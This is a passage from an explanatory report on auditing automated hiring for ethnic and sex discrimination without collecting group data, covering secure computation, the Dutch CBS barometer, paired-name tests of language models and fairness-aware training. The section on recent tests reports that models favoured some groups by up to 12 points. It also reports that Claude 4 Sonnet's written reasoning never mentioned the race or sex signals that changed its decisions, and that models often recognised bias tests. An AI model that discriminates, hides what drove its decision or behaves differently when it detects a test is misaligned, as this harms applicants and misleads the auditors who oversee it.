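3. The product team encrypts its results in a form that others can add up and multiply but not read. The first team weights these encrypted results by the ethnicity probabilities and adds them up.
4. The first team multiplies both parts of each average by the same random number before the product team decrypts them. An average of 34 ÷ 100 might arrive as 238 ÷ 700, which gives the same answer but hides the original totals.

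Adding noise to individual answers reduces accuracy more than adding noise to totals. At ε = 1, the program would have to replace about 65% of the survey answers. An auditor who knows the replacement rate can correct for it on average, but only with a much larger sample. LinkedIn's ε of 4.5 keeps most answers true and offers little protection by itself, so the company relies mainly on encryption, prompt deletion and internal rules.

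Osoba and colleagues compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else in a system that ranks members, and found no statistically significant sign of unjustified ranking in the top six places. In a second ranking system, which recommends items to members, they compared all six categories and found that the margins of error overlapped. But every group's score for ranking quality was below 80% of the figure for the full test data. They think the most likely cause is that the audit left out members abroad and in some US states with stricter privacy laws.

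These findings are weaker than the "low bias" label suggests. Two margins of error can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. Weighting by probability can also understate disparities, as it did with American mortgage data, and encryption does not correct the estimates. Both teams also work for LinkedIn, so members have to trust one company to keep the teams separate. Airbnb and Meta, by contrast, brought in outside organisations for similar measurements.

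### The Dutch statistics office

A statistics office may already have records of where everyone's family comes from, so nobody has to ask or guess. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) offers a Cultural Diversity Barometer to organisations with more than 250 employees. Its *Barometer Culturele Diversiteit* for the accountancy firm BDO covers the firm's staff at the end of 2025, so the scheme is still in use.

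According to the Dutch Social and Economic Council (SER), the employer sends details of its employees to Statistics Netherlands (CBS), which replaces the identifying details with a meaningless number. CBS links the records to its own data on origin and returns tables showing the percentages of staff whose origins are in the Netherlands, elsewhere in Europe and outside Europe. The employer never receives an individual's origin. A government letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament, says a pilot with eight employers required no new data about staff.

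CBS explains that employers can also ask for results by salary scale or job level, or for people who joined, moved up or left. The minister gave parliament an invented example, published by the Tweede Kamer, in which 25% of all staff had what was then called a non-Western migration background, but 8% did in one department and 59% in another.

The barometer doesn't depend on who chooses to answer but, like the American EEO-1 report, it leaves out rejected applicants. CBS could in principle run the same analysis on applicants if employers sent it every applicant's details and result. This would be the most complete audit by origin described here, but it would need a legal basis and a way to inform applicants. Like French data on parents' birthplaces, it would miss the grandchildren of immigrants, because CBS counts them as Dutch by origin if their parents were born in the Netherlands.

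Some people object even when only totals are returned. Erasmus Magazine's *Some staff members refuse to participate in 'diversity barometer'* reports that 430 of the 5,461 staff whom Utrecht University approached objected, and that the university suspended its delivery of data to CBS. If objectors differ from other staff, the barometer's results are biased in the same way as voluntary answers, though less severely.

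| | Split answers | LinkedIn | Dutch barometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of group data | Applicants' answers | Estimates from names and places, with some members' answers | Government records of origin |
| People covered | Applicants who choose to answer | Most US members | Employees |
| Who handles individual data | Third party, briefly | A program within LinkedIn | Statistics office |
| Use so far | Trial with a simulated third party | In regular use | In regular use |
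| Main weakness for a hiring audit | Few and unrepresentative answers | Inaccurate estimates | No rejected applicants |

### Who could be the third party, and who would pay

He and colleagues suggest a research centre or a non-profit as the third party, which the survey participants also preferred. They leave open which organisations should qualify, who should choose and supervise the third party, and how often it should monitor a tool. An equality body would have relevant expertise, but employers might fear that it would use the results against them. A statistics office has experience with confidential data, but applicants who distrust the government may avoid it.

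Finding such a body can be difficult. According to the Open Data Institute, a project on pay gaps in Boston used secure computation instead of a trusted arbiter, which had been hard to identify. Employers split up payroll data they already held, so no single outsider needed to see it. In hiring, secure computation cannot replace the work of approaching applicants and collecting their answers.

InfoJobs' dashboard took a data scientist about five months, with help from colleagues, even without a real third party. A working scheme would add the costs of staff, security and contact with applicants. Gift cards of $5 for 900 donors from each of two groups would cost another $9,000. If the employer chooses and pays the third party, the third party has a reason to please it. Employers or vendors could instead pay into a common fund that a regulator distributes, which would weaken that incentive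 and spread the cost over many audits. Small employers would probably have to pool their results anyway to get enough answers.

### Whether the scheme fits Article 4a

If the protocol relies on applicants' explicit consent instead of Article 4a, that article's ban on access by other parties does not apply. The consent form should then name both the employer and the third party, because the shares the employer holds may count as personal data.

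The ban on passing data to others matters if an employer collects the answers itself under Article 4a, because it would have to give another organisation one of the two shares of each answer. The employer could argue that this gives the other organisation no access to the data, since −57 alone reveals nothing about anyone. This argument has some support from *EDPS v SRB* (2025), in which the Court of Justice accepted that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. But the two shares together still contain every answer, and a court may read the ban as covering data in any form.

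A strict reading of Article 4a, under which holding a share counts as access, would rule out secure computation between two organisations. This would conflict with the article's own requirement for state-of-the-art security, because such computation is among the strongest protections available. Guidance from the European Commission or the data protection authorities could settle whether a share counts as access.

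The scheme may also help employers in Denmark. An employer that holds only random-looking numbers and later sees a total for several hundred people has arguably not obtained information about any applicant's ethnic origin, though commissioning the audit and using the results would still be legally risky.

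## Tests with altered or synthetic applications

An auditor who writes the applications does not have to ask for or guess anyone's protected attributes. A paired test submits applications that are identical except for a signal of a protected attribute, such as the name, and compares the outcomes. The GDPR's limits on special category data and the Danish ban on obtaining information about ethnic origin do not apply to these applicants, because they do not exist. An auditor who starts from real CVs still has to anonymise them or find a legal basis for using them.

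Economists have long run such tests on human recruiters. In an American experiment published in 2004, applications with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than similar ones with typically Black names. A 2022 study of 108 large companies found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted the 2022 design to language models.

### How a paired test works

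Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no when asked whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The model received one profile at a time, so it could not compare the two.

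This produced 24,024 pairs for each model. In most of them both candidates got the same answer, so the gap depends on the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If b and c are those two counts and n is the number of pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is:

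1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The margin of error here is 0.30 points, so the gap lies between about 1.82 and 2.43. The formula treats all pairs as independent, although each advertisement is used in four of them. To allow for this, Gao and colleagues drew whole advertisements at random 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time, which gave the same range.

The same gap in percentage points can give different impact ratios. A gap of 2.12 points gives a ratio of 0.83 when the pass rates are 10% and 12.12%, but 0.97 when they are 80% and 82.12%. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor averages the score differences between paired applications, then counts how many candidates the difference moves across the employer's threshold.

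### What a name signals

Auditors usually choose names using records that link names to ethnicity and sex. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, from a list based on voter and mortgage records. It adds common surnames that are strongly associated with race in the census.

A name can also suggest an applicant's social class, age or country of birth. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, acknowledge that their test cannot separate race from the social class a name suggests. First names go in and out of fashion, so replacing Madison with Gladys makes a candidate seem older. *AgentFairBench* (2026) adds that Hispanic names may suggest the applicant was born abroad, which is not the same as ethnic origin in EU law. Auditors can reduce the problem by using many names per group and asking people beforehand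 what age and class they associate with each name.

A CV without a name can still signal race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to CVs without names. Language models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signals of race and sex, which suggests that race was at least partly responsible.

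Changing the name may not be enough in languages with grammatical gender. A French CV that changes Thomas to Anna but keeps "directeur" pairs a female name with a masculine job title. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested matching models on invented freelancers and their demographic "twins", and found disparities in languages with grammatical gender. Subtler cues in a CV's wording can also reveal the applicant's demographic group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research that found this in CVs without identifying details.

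### What recent tests found

Of the models Gao and colleagues tested, 13 were released since 2024, and none of those significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Findings that language models prefer White men are therefore a poor guide to current tools. But the law also protects men and White applicants, so a gap that favours women or Black applicants is no safer for an employer.

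Karvonen and Marks tested models on 111 real IT CVs and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were small. When they added the company's name, location and a description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all their tests, the gaps reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the signal of race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either, so auditors cannot rely on a tool's own explanations.

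Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 12 invented CVs, each submitted under 40 different names. They found no significant effect of race when the models rated, shortlisted or ranked candidates. The shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points.

A small average gap can hide large differences in individual cases. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) put either a surname linked to protected castes and tribes or another surname on 210 synthetic CVs for Indian jobs. They found no significant average effect in four open-weight models. But one model scored a surgeon called Rahul Damor at 30 and an otherwise identical Rahul Tiwari at 70, and another model favoured a surname from the protected category by 23 points. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, and some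 of the variation may be random. Even so, an auditor should report how many pairs had different outcomes as well as the average gap. In Gao and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B treated the two candidates differently in 15% of pairs, although its overall gap was 3 points.

| Study | Models | Applications | Average effect of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 pairs per model | From 2.1 points for White names to 3.0 for Black names |
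| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models available by mid-2025 | 111 real CVs | Up to 12 points for Black or female candidates |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five newer models | 12 CVs under 40 names each | None significant |
| Roy and colleagues | Four open-weight models | 210 synthetic CVs | None significant for caste |

### Why the results conflict

Part of the explanation is that developers keep changing their models. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, the racial gap was 2.1 points in favor of White names in 2023, 0.6 points in favor of Black names in 2024, and close to zero in 2026. The researchers suspect that later stages of training caused the change, but they did not test this.

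Including company details in the prompts also matters, as it produced large gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without those details. They also tested newer models, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether the models had improved or Vohra and Ravikiran's test was too simple.

Asking a tool for a yes-or-no decision can hide an effect that its scores would show. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, and one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5. The same model still shortlisted every version when asked for a yes or no. If a tool passes nearly everyone, a test of its yes-or-no decisions will find little difference between names. In side-by-side comparisons, auditors also have to vary the order of the CVs, because Roy and colleagues found that later CVs had an advantage, while Vohra and Ravikiran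 found a slight advantage for the first.

Models can also identify an obvious test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under different names, and every model ranked all four equally. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked copies equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the equal ranks for different names do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. The researchers therefore relied on rankings of candidates with different qualifications, a task the models rarely described as a test.

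A finding of no bias means little if the test could not have detected bias. To check whether their test could, Vohra and Ravikiran added known disparities to rankings of medical cases. They measured an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less. An auditor of a hiring tool can do the same check, and should test the vendor's complete product with the employer's own job advertisements. Testing only the underlying language model would miss the effect of the vendor's instructions, and an update to the model or the instructions could change the result.

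### Synthetic CVs

Language models can write the test CVs too, which makes it easier to repeat an audit after each update. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, developed at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. The system first writes CVs without signs of identity, then adds a single signal of sex, age, residence, language or disability. The researchers separate these steps because a model that rewrites a whole CV may also make the candidate sound more or less qualified.

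In their demonstration, each of nine kinds of signal changed the shortlist status of at most 3.2% of candidates, within the 5% limit. But each shortlist had only ten places for 100 candidates, and as many candidates entered as left, so up to 16% of those shortlisted lost their place. The equal numbers also suggest that the altered CVs competed only with each other. A penalty that lowered all their scores equally would then have left the ranking unchanged. The average score would still reveal such a penalty, so an auditor should either check both average scores and shortlist changes or rank altered CVs against unaltered ones.

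Other synthetic CVs imitate the careers of real people from different groups. FINDHR, the European research project behind the InfoJobs trial, collected 1,211 CVs from volunteers who also stated attributes such as their age, sex, religion and disability. Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025), in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, describe how the team used 948 of them to produce 1,730 synthetic ones:

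1. The team removed names and contact details, translated the CVs into English and separated employers and universities from the rest of each record.
2. For a chosen sector, level of experience and protected attribute, a program found at least 20 matching donors. It then combined related jobs, degrees and skills from their CVs.
3. The program rejected results that were too close to a donor's CV, and a research assistant removed implausible careers.

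Because these CVs draw on the careers of women or minority members, they could in principle reveal a disadvantage unrelated to names. They are less suited to detecting a penalty for career gaps. The program picks jobs at random from a related set, provided they are in chronological order, so some gaps may come from the program rather than from the lives of the people whose careers were used.

The set is also small, with about 135 CVs for each sex spread over six mostly office-based sectors. If a tool passed 34% of the women's CVs and 46% of the men's, the margin of error on the 12-point gap would be almost 12 points. Each CV represents only one attribute, so an auditor cannot examine minority women separately. The set has no CVs based on disabled donors, and Christianity is the only religion it covers.

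People asked to tell real, donated CVs from synthetic ones were right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A hiring tool might still treat the two kinds differently. A better check would be to run the same tool on both sets and compare the gaps it produced between groups. Saldivar and colleagues report no such comparison, and their protocol requires them to destroy the donated CVs after publication. At a FINDHR panel reported by WIDE+, Gatzioura recommended synthetic data for testing before release and stressed the role of real data in monitoring afterwards.

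### Auditing a single decision

An auditor can also alter a real application and score it again. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) proposes a method for this. The auditor divides the tool's inputs into legitimate qualifications and protected attributes or their proxies. For each applicant, the auditor sets the protected inputs to the values of the most successful group, leaves the qualifications unchanged and runs the tool again. The auditor then records how far the score moves and whether the decision changes.

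Barach tested the method on simple models trained for the study, using two public datasets, one of American incomes and one of criminal defendants. Barach did not test it on CVs or a vendor's product. In the income data, the model predicted who earned more than $50,000, and Barach treated a positive prediction as a pass. Changing the protected inputs altered 8% of decisions, and 0.9% of people failed who would otherwise have passed.

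One woman's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to pass. The accompanying explanation attributed 21.5 points to her sex, age and race, leaving about 17 points of the increase unexplained. Barach also reports that the size of the score change identifies altered decisions very accurately. But the method uses the same rescoring to define an altered decision, so this accuracy does not show that it finds discrimination.

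The models received sex, race and age group directly, which a hiring vendor would normally avoid. For a typical CV tool, the auditor would have to decide which features count as proxies. If the auditor treats a career gap as a legitimate measure of experience, they will leave it in the CVs and find no problem. If they treat it as a proxy, removing the gap from every CV in the earlier career-gap example would let about 200 more people pass, but the auditor would need to know the applicants' sex to learn that 160 of them were women.

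Correcting every altered decision in the income data raised women's impact ratio from 0.08 to only 0.45, because education and working hours also differed between men and women. The method may be more useful to an individual. For example, rescoring a rejected mother's CV without her career gap could show whether she was denied an interview because of the gap.

### Testing features that differ between groups

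A paired test detects whether a tool responds to the signal. If a tool gives a lower score because the name is a woman's, that is close to direct discrimination. If both versions get the same score, the auditor learns only that the name made no difference. The tool that penalises career gaps would give Anna and Thomas the same score, even though its impact ratio for women would still be 0.74.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) addresses this problem by also changing the features that depend on the attribute. In its example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and 7,048 in her account. A model of how sex affects earnings and savings estimates that, as a man, she would have had 50,796 and 13,852. The method then compares the bank's decisions on women like her with its decisions on men like her estimated male counterpart. It found more potential discrimination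 than a comparison of women and men with the same finances. But it requires past decisions with each person's sex recorded, and agreement on how sex affects the other features, which the employer and the claimant may well dispute.

Population figures can replace some of the missing records. The auditor submits CVs with and without a career gap to find the pass rate for each. The auditor then weights the two rates by the shares of women and of men in the relevant population who have a gap. With the pass rates and shares from the career-gap example, the ratio is again 0.74, and no applicant has to be asked their sex. However, the result depends heavily on the population figures. *The role of gender in promotion rates in the Australian Finance Industry* (2024) surveyed 400 people and found that close to half of the women and over a third of the men had taken a career break of at least six months.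 With shares of one half and one third, the same tool would have a ratio of 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold. The auditor therefore needs figures for people likely to apply for the job, not for all women and men.

The calculation also assumes that women and men with the same gap have otherwise similar CVs. If the tool also gives lower scores for part-time work, the auditor needs to know how often gaps and part-time work occur together in each group. This usually requires a sample of whole careers that records each person's sex. Official surveys may provide one, but equivalent data on ethnicity will be hard to find in countries that do not record it.

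Adding a three-year employment gap to a test CV either removes three years of the candidate's experience or makes the candidate three years older, so the auditor should try both versions. Asking a language model about employment gaps cannot replace these tests. In *BiasLab* (2026), the answers from all ten models tested supported the view that people with gaps perform as well as others, but those answers do not show how any of the models would score a CV.

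A test that alters career gaps could also help a rejected applicant who relies on general labour-market statistics in court, as Schuch-Ghannadan did, because it could provide evidence that the tool penalises gaps.

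## Training models to be fair without group labels

The audits in the preceding sections look for discrimination in a finished tool. Developers can also try to prevent it while training the model, using one of several methods that need little or no information about anyone's sex or ethnicity. These methods change the tool but do not measure whether it has become fair, so a vendor that uses one still needs an audit. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) propose one such method in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* and acknowledge that its effect is hard to evaluate in a real application where nobody has group data.

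### Removing proxies

Proxy reduction removes or weakens features linked to a protected attribute. It is the most common approach in hiring and accounts for seven of the twelve mitigation methods that Fabris and colleagues list.

The simplest method deletes or replaces words on a fixed list. A program might strip first names, titles and words such as "waitress" from a CV, or change "his" to "theirs". The developer needs no group data for this, but the list contains only the words its author thought of. In a test of sorting short biographies by occupation, deleting such words moderately narrowed the gap between women's and men's true-positive rates. Fabris and colleagues consider word lists a weak method in general, because many other details in a text indicate sex.

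A more thorough version requires a sample of CVs from people whose sex is known:

1. The developer trains a classifier to guess sex from the text of these CVs.
2. A program works out which words contribute most to the guesses, and deletes them.
3. The developer repeats both steps until the classifier guesses poorly.

On real CVs, this made sex much harder to guess and only slightly reduced the screening model's performance. The developer does not need to know the sex of the applicants the tool later scores, so a panel of volunteers could supply the sample.

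Another method, name decorrelation, uses applicants' names instead of group labels. It trains the model so that its internal summary of a CV contains as little information as possible about the name. In one test this narrowed the gap in true-positive rates between women and men, but not the gaps between ethnic groups. The method's status under the GDPR is uncertain. Papageorgiou treats surnames used to infer ethnicity as special category data, but accepts that the analysis may differ if a surname serves only as a rough signal and nobody infers the attribute. Name decorrelation does not infer anyone's ethnicity, so it may not count as processing special category data.

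Fabris and colleagues suggest that proxy reduction is popular because it fits the ban on direct discrimination and the tool can score applicants without data on their group. By contrast, LinkedIn's method of re-ranking search results to balance women and men requires each candidate's gender. Pymetrics and the video interview company HireVue have used proxy reduction when tests before release showed an impact ratio below 0.8. They therefore had group data to check the result.

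The method can reduce large disparities, but it has not convincingly reduced smaller ones. Improvements on the developer's test sample may also not carry over to real applicants. *PopResume* (2026) examined 80 test cases in which the CVs did not state protected attributes. In 49 of them, the results indicated that the model had inferred an attribute from other details, such as names or education, and used it in the score. The study calls this direct discrimination, although a European court might require a closer link between those details and the attribute.

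### Keeping a proxy but limiting its influence

Deleting proxies for a protected attribute can make a model less accurate and widen some gaps between groups. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, trained models to predict which Americans earned more than $50,000. When they removed age, marital status and family relationship to make the model fairer to women, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 80.1%. The gap between the shares of women and men predicted to earn that much narrowed from 8.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but among people who actually did, it grew from 4.6 to 12.4 points.

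Their own method keeps these features but penalises the model when its predictions rise or fall with them. It needs no group labels, but someone must judge which features are proxies. The model's accuracy was 83.2%, and the two gaps were 6.6 and 2.5 points.

The mathematical guarantee behind the method is weak for most proxies. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the protected attribute, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even if the model's predictions have no correlation at all with the proxy, their correlation with the attribute can be as high as:

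√(1 − ρ²)

For a very close proxy with ρ = 0.9, the limit is 0.44. In the career-gap example, the correlation between sex and having a gap is about 0.35, so the limit is 0.94, which rules out almost nothing. On the income data, the gap in positive predictions fell further, to 5.7 points, when Zhao and colleagues penalised randomly chosen features instead, so some of the improvement may come simply from restraining the model.

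### Protecting the worst-off hidden group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can perform well overall while making large errors for a small group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, address this with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The developer first chooses α, the smallest share of the population that a group worth protecting might make up. The program then looks for the model settings θ that minimise:

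the highest value, over every permitted reweighting Q, of the average loss under Q

The loss is the size of the model's error for one person. A reweighting Q counts some people in the training data more heavily and others less. Q may differ from the original data by at most (1/α − 1)², measured by chi-squared divergence. This limit lets Q put all its weight on any group that makes up at least α of the data. The highest average loss under any allowed Q is therefore at least as high as the loss of the worst-off group of that size, so reducing it lowers the upper limit on that group's loss.

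Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the method with two hidden groups, one making up 10% of the data. In a hiring version of their example, an employer wants a single estimate of how many weeks of training new recruits need. Nine in ten recruits need two weeks and the rest need six. The loss is the number of weeks by which the estimate is wrong.

| Estimate | Loss for the 90% | Loss for the 10% | Average loss | Loss of the worse-off group |
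|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 3 weeks | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 4 weeks | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5 weeks | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 3 |

Ordinary training would give two weeks, because that minimizes the average loss. DRO with α = 10% would give four. DRO does not need group labels, since it uses only the size of each person's error. In practice, it ignores losses below a threshold and squares the excess above it, so large errors dominate the training. The tradeoff in this example is large because the model has only one number to adjust. A model with many settings can sometimes help one group without making the other much worse off.

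Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets written in either African-American or Standard American English, then used the responses to simulate how users would react over time. For tweets in African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for tweets in Standard American English. The researchers call their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans or admissions because the groups it protects may differ from those that have historically suffered discrimination, and this objection also applies to hiring.

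### Letting a second model set the weights

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), the method of Lahoti and colleagues, also gives more weight to people for whom the model errs, but only where the errors form a pattern. It trains two models in turn:

1. The first model, the learner, predicts the recorded outcome from each person's features.
2. The second model, the adversary, gives each person a number f between 0 and 1, based on their features and recorded outcome. Training adjusts the adversary to make the learner's weighted loss as high as possible.
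3. The program converts these numbers into weights. With n people, a person's weight is 1 + n × f ÷ (the sum of everyone's f).
4. Training adjusts the learner to reduce the weighted loss, and the cycle starts again.

If the adversary gives four applicants the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, their weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. An error on the fourth applicant then counts about 2.7 times as much as an equally large error on any of the others. The 1 in the formula ensures that every applicant counts in training.

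Lahoti and colleagues got the best results from a very simple adversary. It can raise the weight of a region of the data, such as "applicants with long career gaps whom the employer rated as suitable", but it cannot pick out 50 unrelated people whose records contain mistakes.

They compared the methods on three public datasets using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome above one with a negative outcome. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the lowest AUC of any group, with DRO tuned for the best overall performance.

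| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law students) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL improved results slightly on two datasets and worsened them slightly on the third. The smallest group in the income data gained more, rising from 0.875 to 0.942. DRO did much worse than ordinary training on the law student and defendant data. Lahoti and colleagues attribute its poor result on the defendant data to errors in the recorded outcomes.

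### Later surveys and benchmarks

These gains may not hold up on better data. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points to research that found Adult and COMPAS, two of the three datasets in the table, unsuitable for comparing mitigation methods. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared methods on seven datasets and found that a carefully tuned ordinary model could match or beat the specialised ones, and that no method did best everywhere. That benchmark covers computer vision, so its results may not apply to hiring, but they do show why a vendor should compare a fairness method with a well-tuned ordinary model before claiming that the method is an improvement.

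Tests on recruitment data have mostly examined proxy reduction. Neither DRO nor ARL is among the twelve hiring methods in Fabris and colleagues' survey, so the evidence for using them on CVs is indirect.

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also discusses individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly and doesn't need groups. But somebody has to define "similar". Employers and rejected applicants often disagree about whether an applicant with a four-year career gap is similar to one without.

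Developers can also train on estimated group membership, but errors in the estimates affect the model. *Hidden or Inferred Fair Learning-To-Rank With Unknown Demographics* (Olulana, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) found that ranking models trained to be fair may become more biased as these errors grow.

### When the methods fail

DRO can treat bad records as a disadvantaged group. Suppose every recruit in the training example needs two weeks, but a clerk typed six for one in ten of them. The data would look the same as before, and DRO would again choose four weeks, which is now wrong for everyone. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that the "worst-off group" may consist mainly of misclassified cases. Lahoti and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing some of the recorded outcomes. With α set at 20%, DRO performed about as well as ARL until more than 20% of the outcomes were wrong,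 when its performance dropped sharply. ARL also got worse as errors increased, but less steeply.

Lowering α to protect smaller groups increases this risk. The limit on reweighting is 81 when α is 10%, but 2,401 when α is 2%, which might be the share of applicants with a particular disability. With the higher limit, a few unusual records can dominate training.

ARL depends on the adversary being able to find a group from its members' features and outcomes. In the COMPAS data, a simple model could predict defendants' race with only 61% accuracy, which may help explain why ARL did not help there. Religion may be even harder to predict from a CV. The adversary may also find a group the developer was not trying to protect, such as applicants with unusual job titles, while the model continues to disadvantage women.

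The most serious problem for hiring arises when the developer treats past decisions as correct. Suppose an employer's recruiters passed 34% of women and 46% of men, partly because they undervalued women with career gaps. Measured against those decisions, a model that copies every one makes no errors for either sex. DRO and ARL then have nothing to correct, although the impact ratio is 0.74. If the model began to pass more women, the extra passes would count as errors, and either method could push women's pass rate back down.

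*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) avoids this difficulty when it evaluates a CV-scoring tool. The tool learns from gender-biased scores, but the dataset also contains "blind" scores balanced between women and men, so the researchers can check the results against those. Employers rarely have a second set of scores without the bias.

### Why equal errors do not satisfy the law

Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2024) explain in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* that methods that use no group labels generally aim at measures such as equal accuracy. A claim of indirect discrimination depends instead on whether a rule disadvantages a group and whether the employer can justify it. A method can improve measures such as equal accuracy while making it harder for the employer to defend against such a claim. Zhao and colleagues found this when they tested ARL on the same three datasets.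 The table gives the gaps between groups in positive predictions, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Among people with a positive outcome: ordinary training | The same: ARL | Among everyone: ordinary training | The same: ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.6 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 14.1 |
| LSAC | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS | 24.2 | 19.7 | 17.1 | 28.6 |

ARL narrowed the gap between groups among people with a positive outcome but widened it among everyone, although the changes for law students were small compared with the variation between runs. In a hiring tool, the gap among everyone would be the difference in selection rates. This gap probably widened because the recorded outcomes differ between groups. More men than women in the income data earn over $50,000, so a model that matches the data more closely can predict high incomes for even more men.

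Neither distributionally robust optimization (DRO) nor adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) is designed to find a less discriminatory selection rule, so neither helps an employer show that its tool is necessary. Proxy reduction is more useful here because it produces a version of the model without the disputed feature, and the vendor can compare that version's accuracy with the original's.

### The case for using them anyway

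DRO and ARL require no protected attributes, declared or estimated, so they avoid the legal limits on obtaining that data. A vendor that cannot lawfully obtain ethnicity data may have few other ways to reduce ethnic bias. The methods can also help groups that no questionnaire would list, such as older women with foreign qualifications, if the model makes unusually large errors about them. Any loss of overall performance may be small, since ARL slightly improved performance on two of Lahoti and colleagues' three datasets.

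Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) seems a better choice than distributionally robust optimization (DRO) where the records contain many mistakes. Neither helps much if the only outcomes available are past hiring decisions. A vendor would do better to train on something less dependent on recruiters' preferences, such as work samples that assessors marked without knowing who produced them.

The vendor can then test ARL on an attribute it may lawfully record. In most of Europe, it could compare selection rates for women and men before and after applying ARL. If the gap widened, the vendor would have a good reason to abandon ARL. If it narrowed, that would be encouraging, but it would not show that ARL had also helped ethnic minorities, whose CVs may not differ from other applicants' in the same ways that women's differ from men's.
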